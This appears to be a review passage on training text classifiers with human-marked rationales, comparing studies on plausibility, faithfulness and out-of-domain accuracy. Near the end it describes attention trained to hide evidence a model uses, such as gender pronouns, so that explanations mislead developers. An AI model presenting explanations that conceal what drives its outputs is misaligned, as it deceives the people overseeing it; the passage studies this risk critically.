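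The baseline was also unusually low. Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, whose attention was not trained on human marks, had an IOU F1 of 0.130, a token F1 of 0.497 and an AUPRC of 0.778. SRA's AUPRC was 0.753, so its ranking of all words was slightly worse than that BERT's. The "2.4× better explainability" in the SRA paper's abstract refers only to IOU F1.

The abstract also describes SRA's explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. SRA scored worse than ordinary BERT attention on comprehensiveness (0.417 compared with 0.447) but better on sufficiency (−0.013 compared with 0.057). The paper gives neither score for its own classifier at λ = 0, which would be the fairest comparison.

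The Portuguese results are less favourable. The next table compares SRA with post-hoc explanations of the same kind of BERT model trained without marks:

| Explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| SRA attention | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.670 | 0.909 |
| SHAP | 0.683 | 0.846 |

SRA's attention matches the marks better, but removing the words it highlights lowers the classifier's confidence only about half as much. The two results come from different trained classifiers, and the SRA classifier may be less sensitive to missing words. Running LIME on the SRA classifier would show whether it is.

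The researchers tested SRA in both languages on held-out posts from the datasets used for training, so the results don't show how it performs on posts from other sources.

In one of the paper's examples, a post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, and the classifier correctly labels it as not offensive. The trained head puts 99% of its attention on the slur, which is what an annotator would have marked in a hateful post. The slur probably did affect the label, but the friendly context, which presumably decided it, gets almost no attention.

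### Training the classifier but not the explainer

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, kept the explanation out of the loss on purpose. They wanted to change the classifier's decisions, not teach it to produce convincing explanations. Their extra term compares the raw score s of the correct class for the marked words alone with its score for random words from the same text:

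contrastive loss = −ln [exp(s(marked)) / (exp(s(marked)) + Σ exp(s(random_j)))]

Suppose the classifier's score for "positive" is 3 when its input is only "acting is a delight", and 1 when its input is either of two random selections. The loss is then 0.24. If all three scores were equal, it would be 1.10.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that add up to one. Resck and colleagues trained many versions with different weights to see how much accuracy they had to give up for better agreement. In most experiments they froze the language model and trained only the final layer that turns its output into a class. They then explained the results with LIME or SHAP.

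The table shows changes in percentage points for accuracy and AUPRC. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so a positive change is an improvement in every column.

| Classifier and dataset | Explainer | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | LIME | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Large, HateXplain | LIME | −0.7 | +2.5 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
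| BERT-Large, HateXplain | SHAP | −0.7 | +8.8 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Word counts, HateXplain | LIME | −9.4 | +7.0 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| DistilBERT, Movie Reviews | LIME | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT, tweets | LIME | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Agreement rose in every row, usually by a small amount. Accuracy usually fell little, but the simple word-count classifier lost more than nine points. The two BERT-Large rows describe the same trained classifier, so the apparent improvement in agreement also depends on the explainer.

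These gains are probably a little too high. Resck and colleagues chose one version per experiment by hand from a plot of test results, which favours versions that happened to do well on those texts. They also report that DistilBERT's AUPRC on HateXplain rose by 3.3 points instead of 1.1 when they left out texts whose explanations had matched the marks perfectly from the start. Part of that difference is automatic, since perfect scores can't rise and LIME's scores vary from run to run.

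Sufficiency also improved partly because the training resembles the test. The contrastive loss teaches the classifier to give high scores to a few marked words on their own, and the sufficiency test gives it only a few highlighted words. Comprehensiveness, which the training doesn't target, changed little and fell more often than it rose.

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, asked whether collecting marks is worth the effort at all. Their classifiers read pathology reports and chose among 69 places in the body where a cancer could have started. Specialists had marked passages of about 14 words on average, covering 4% of a report. The researchers added each passage to the training data as a separate short text with the same label. As a control, they added the same number of complete reports instead. The table shows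 the better of their two classifiers, tested on complete reports:

| Training texts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and 96,679 marked passages | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Reports with the marked passages removed | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Marked passages only | 0.780 | 0.426 |

The marked passages helped, but additional reports helped more. Adding a few hundred passages for each of ten common cancers generally made the classifiers worse. The last two rows repeat Zaidan and colleagues' result from 2007. A classifier trained without the marked passages was as accurate as one trained with them, though its lower macro-F1 suggests that the passages matter for rare cancers.

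Metzner and colleagues then measured what share of the marked words in 2,446 test reports received high attention. The share was highest after training on reports and marked passages together, and lowest after training on the marked passages alone. But this classifier has separate attention mechanisms for single tokens and phrases, and for single tokens the further reports raised the share about as much as the marked passages did. Some of the gain in agreement therefore came from more training data, whether or not it contained human marks.

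The researchers ran their deletion tests on the specialists' passages rather than the words the classifier attended to, so the study can't show whether the classifier's attention became more faithful. All reports came from the same three cancer registries, so the study provides little evidence about performance elsewhere.

### Performance on new data

If marks steer a classifier away from accidental patterns, they should help most on texts where those patterns no longer hold. Kamp and colleagues tested this with a dataset of sentences that either contain an argument or don't. In one version, the test sentences cover the same topics as the training sentences. In the other, they cover different topics, so a classifier that has learned the vocabulary of the training topics will do worse.

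They trained four models with and without an alignment loss on the last layer's attention. On new topics, BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, it rose by only 1%, from 0.81 to about 0.82. One would expect this pattern if the marks had taught BERT to rely less on topic words. But on new topics, the other three models did 3 to 7% worse with the marks than without them.

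Kamp and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model and task, using 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 rose in 27 of them. The 95% interval lay entirely above no change in only 10, and the researchers warn that each interval rests on three training runs. The largest gain was 22%, for ModernBERT on HateXplain. Its F1 rose from 0.50 without the marks to about 0.61 with them, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without them. The researchers didn't measure whether attention agreed better with the marks after training.

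Resck and colleagues tested their DistilBERT classifier on HatEval, another collection of hateful tweets. Its accuracy rose by about half a point there but fell by 0.8 points on HateXplain. Another version gained 1.3 points on HatEval and lost 3.6 on HateXplain. The gains on HatEval fit the idea that training on human marks makes a classifier rely less on the quirks of one dataset, but half a point could be chance.

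Even a clear gain on new data would not show that the *content* of the marks caused it, since any extra constraint can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. A control trained on randomly chosen tokens, like Muscato and colleagues' "random" version, would help separate these effects.

### An explainer that learns what people mark

Mihaila's explainer, the small network that learns from marked examples, takes a classifier's attention patterns as input. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy and its performance on new data stay the same. Agreement rises because the explainer is trained to match the human marks. Faithfulness may not rise with it, because the marks don't show which words the classifier used.

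Testing such an explainer on marks it wasn't trained on doesn't solve the problem. If it does well, it has learned something general about how people mark evidence that may carry over to other tasks. But LIME derives its attributions only from the classifier's behaviour, whereas the explainer can also use patterns learned from annotators' marks. If the explainer scores higher than LIME, that may only mean it is better at predicting what people mark.

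Some of this knowledge doesn't require a classifier. Kamp and colleagues also trained networks to predict the marks directly from the text. These networks are far more capable versions of the word-list lookup. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's F1 at this task was 1.6 times that of a rule that gives every token the more common label.

Mihaila's explainer at least receives information from the classifier. If a classifier relies on "zark", its attention may fall on that word, and the explainer could then rank it highly. But annotators don't mark meaningless words, so the training examples would have taught the explainer to rank "delight" above "zark". A test with planted cues would show which influence is stronger.

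### Did the evidence change, or only the display?

When researchers train the classifier itself, either reading is possible. Several measurements, taken before and after training, can help to tell them apart:

| Measurement | If the classifier relies more on marked words | If only the displayed scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of an explainer that was not in the loss | rises | stays the same |
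| Drop in probability when the marked words are removed | grows | stays the same |
| Effect of a planted cue that nobody marked | shrinks | stays the same |

An experiment by Mathew and colleagues provides the first of these measurements. They trained the attention of a recurrent network on the HateXplain marks and explained the network with both attention and LIME. The attention was part of the loss, but LIME was not. The results appear among the baselines in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*:

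| Explanation of the recurrent network | AUPRC without marks | AUPRC with marks | Comprehensiveness without marks | Comprehensiveness with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| LIME | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.308 | 0.343 |

The AUPRC of attention rose by 0.198 and that of LIME by 0.035. LIME uses only the network's outputs, so its smaller rise better indicates how far the network's behaviour moved towards the marked words. Most of the improvement in attention seems to be a change in which words it highlights, rather than in which words the network relies on. Its comprehensiveness supports this, since removing the words with the most attention had almost the same effect on the network's predictions as before, although those words now matched the marks much better.

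Training on human-marked evidence didn't reliably raise agreement with it. When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT this way, AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.626 for attention and from 0.747 to 0.722 for LIME.

The strongest evidence for a real change comes from Resck and colleagues. They never trained LIME or SHAP, so the classifier's outputs must have changed, unless the gains came from chance or from picking the best versions. But LIME masks words, and the training had taught the classifier to respond strongly to marked words in isolation, so some of the change may be in how it responds to fragments rather than complete texts. Testing the classifier on fluent rewrites that each remove one marked word would avoid this problem.

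Kamp and colleagues tested whether training changed the classifier by giving it only the marked words. If training makes a model rely on those words, its probability for them alone should move closer to its probability for the full text. This did not happen for BERT or Pythia, the two models they report, where the differences were larger or more variable than before. This test also uses fragments, but its results don't support the idea that attention training made the marked words more decisive.

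SRA's fairness scores also suggest that the classifier did not switch to different evidence. One score measures how well the classifier separates toxic posts that mention an identity group from normal posts that don't. On HateXplain, this score was 0.817 at λ = 0 and 0.820 at λ = 100, while IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572. A classifier that had switched to different evidence would probably have treated some of these posts differently. The researchers see SRA's advantage over earlier BERT models on this score as a sign that the marks help, but SRA had most of that advantage without them.

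Researchers can train attention to hide the evidence a model uses. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues did this with the occupation model, which used "he" and "she" while barely attending to them. An alignment loss would have the same effect if the human marks left out the pronouns, and such marks often omit words that a classifier uses. Annotators marking evidence for an occupation would highlight "surgery" or "patients" but not the pronouns. A developer who trained the attention to match their marks might wrongly believe that the model had stopped using gender.

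Planted cues would make this risk measurable. A researcher could plant "zark" in the training reviews, train one classifier normally and another with an alignment loss on human marks, and compare how much each one's prediction changes when "zark" is removed. If the change is equally large for both but the second classifier's attention has moved to "delight", the alignment loss has changed only the explanation. If the change is much smaller for the second classifier, the alignment loss has made it rely on other evidence.
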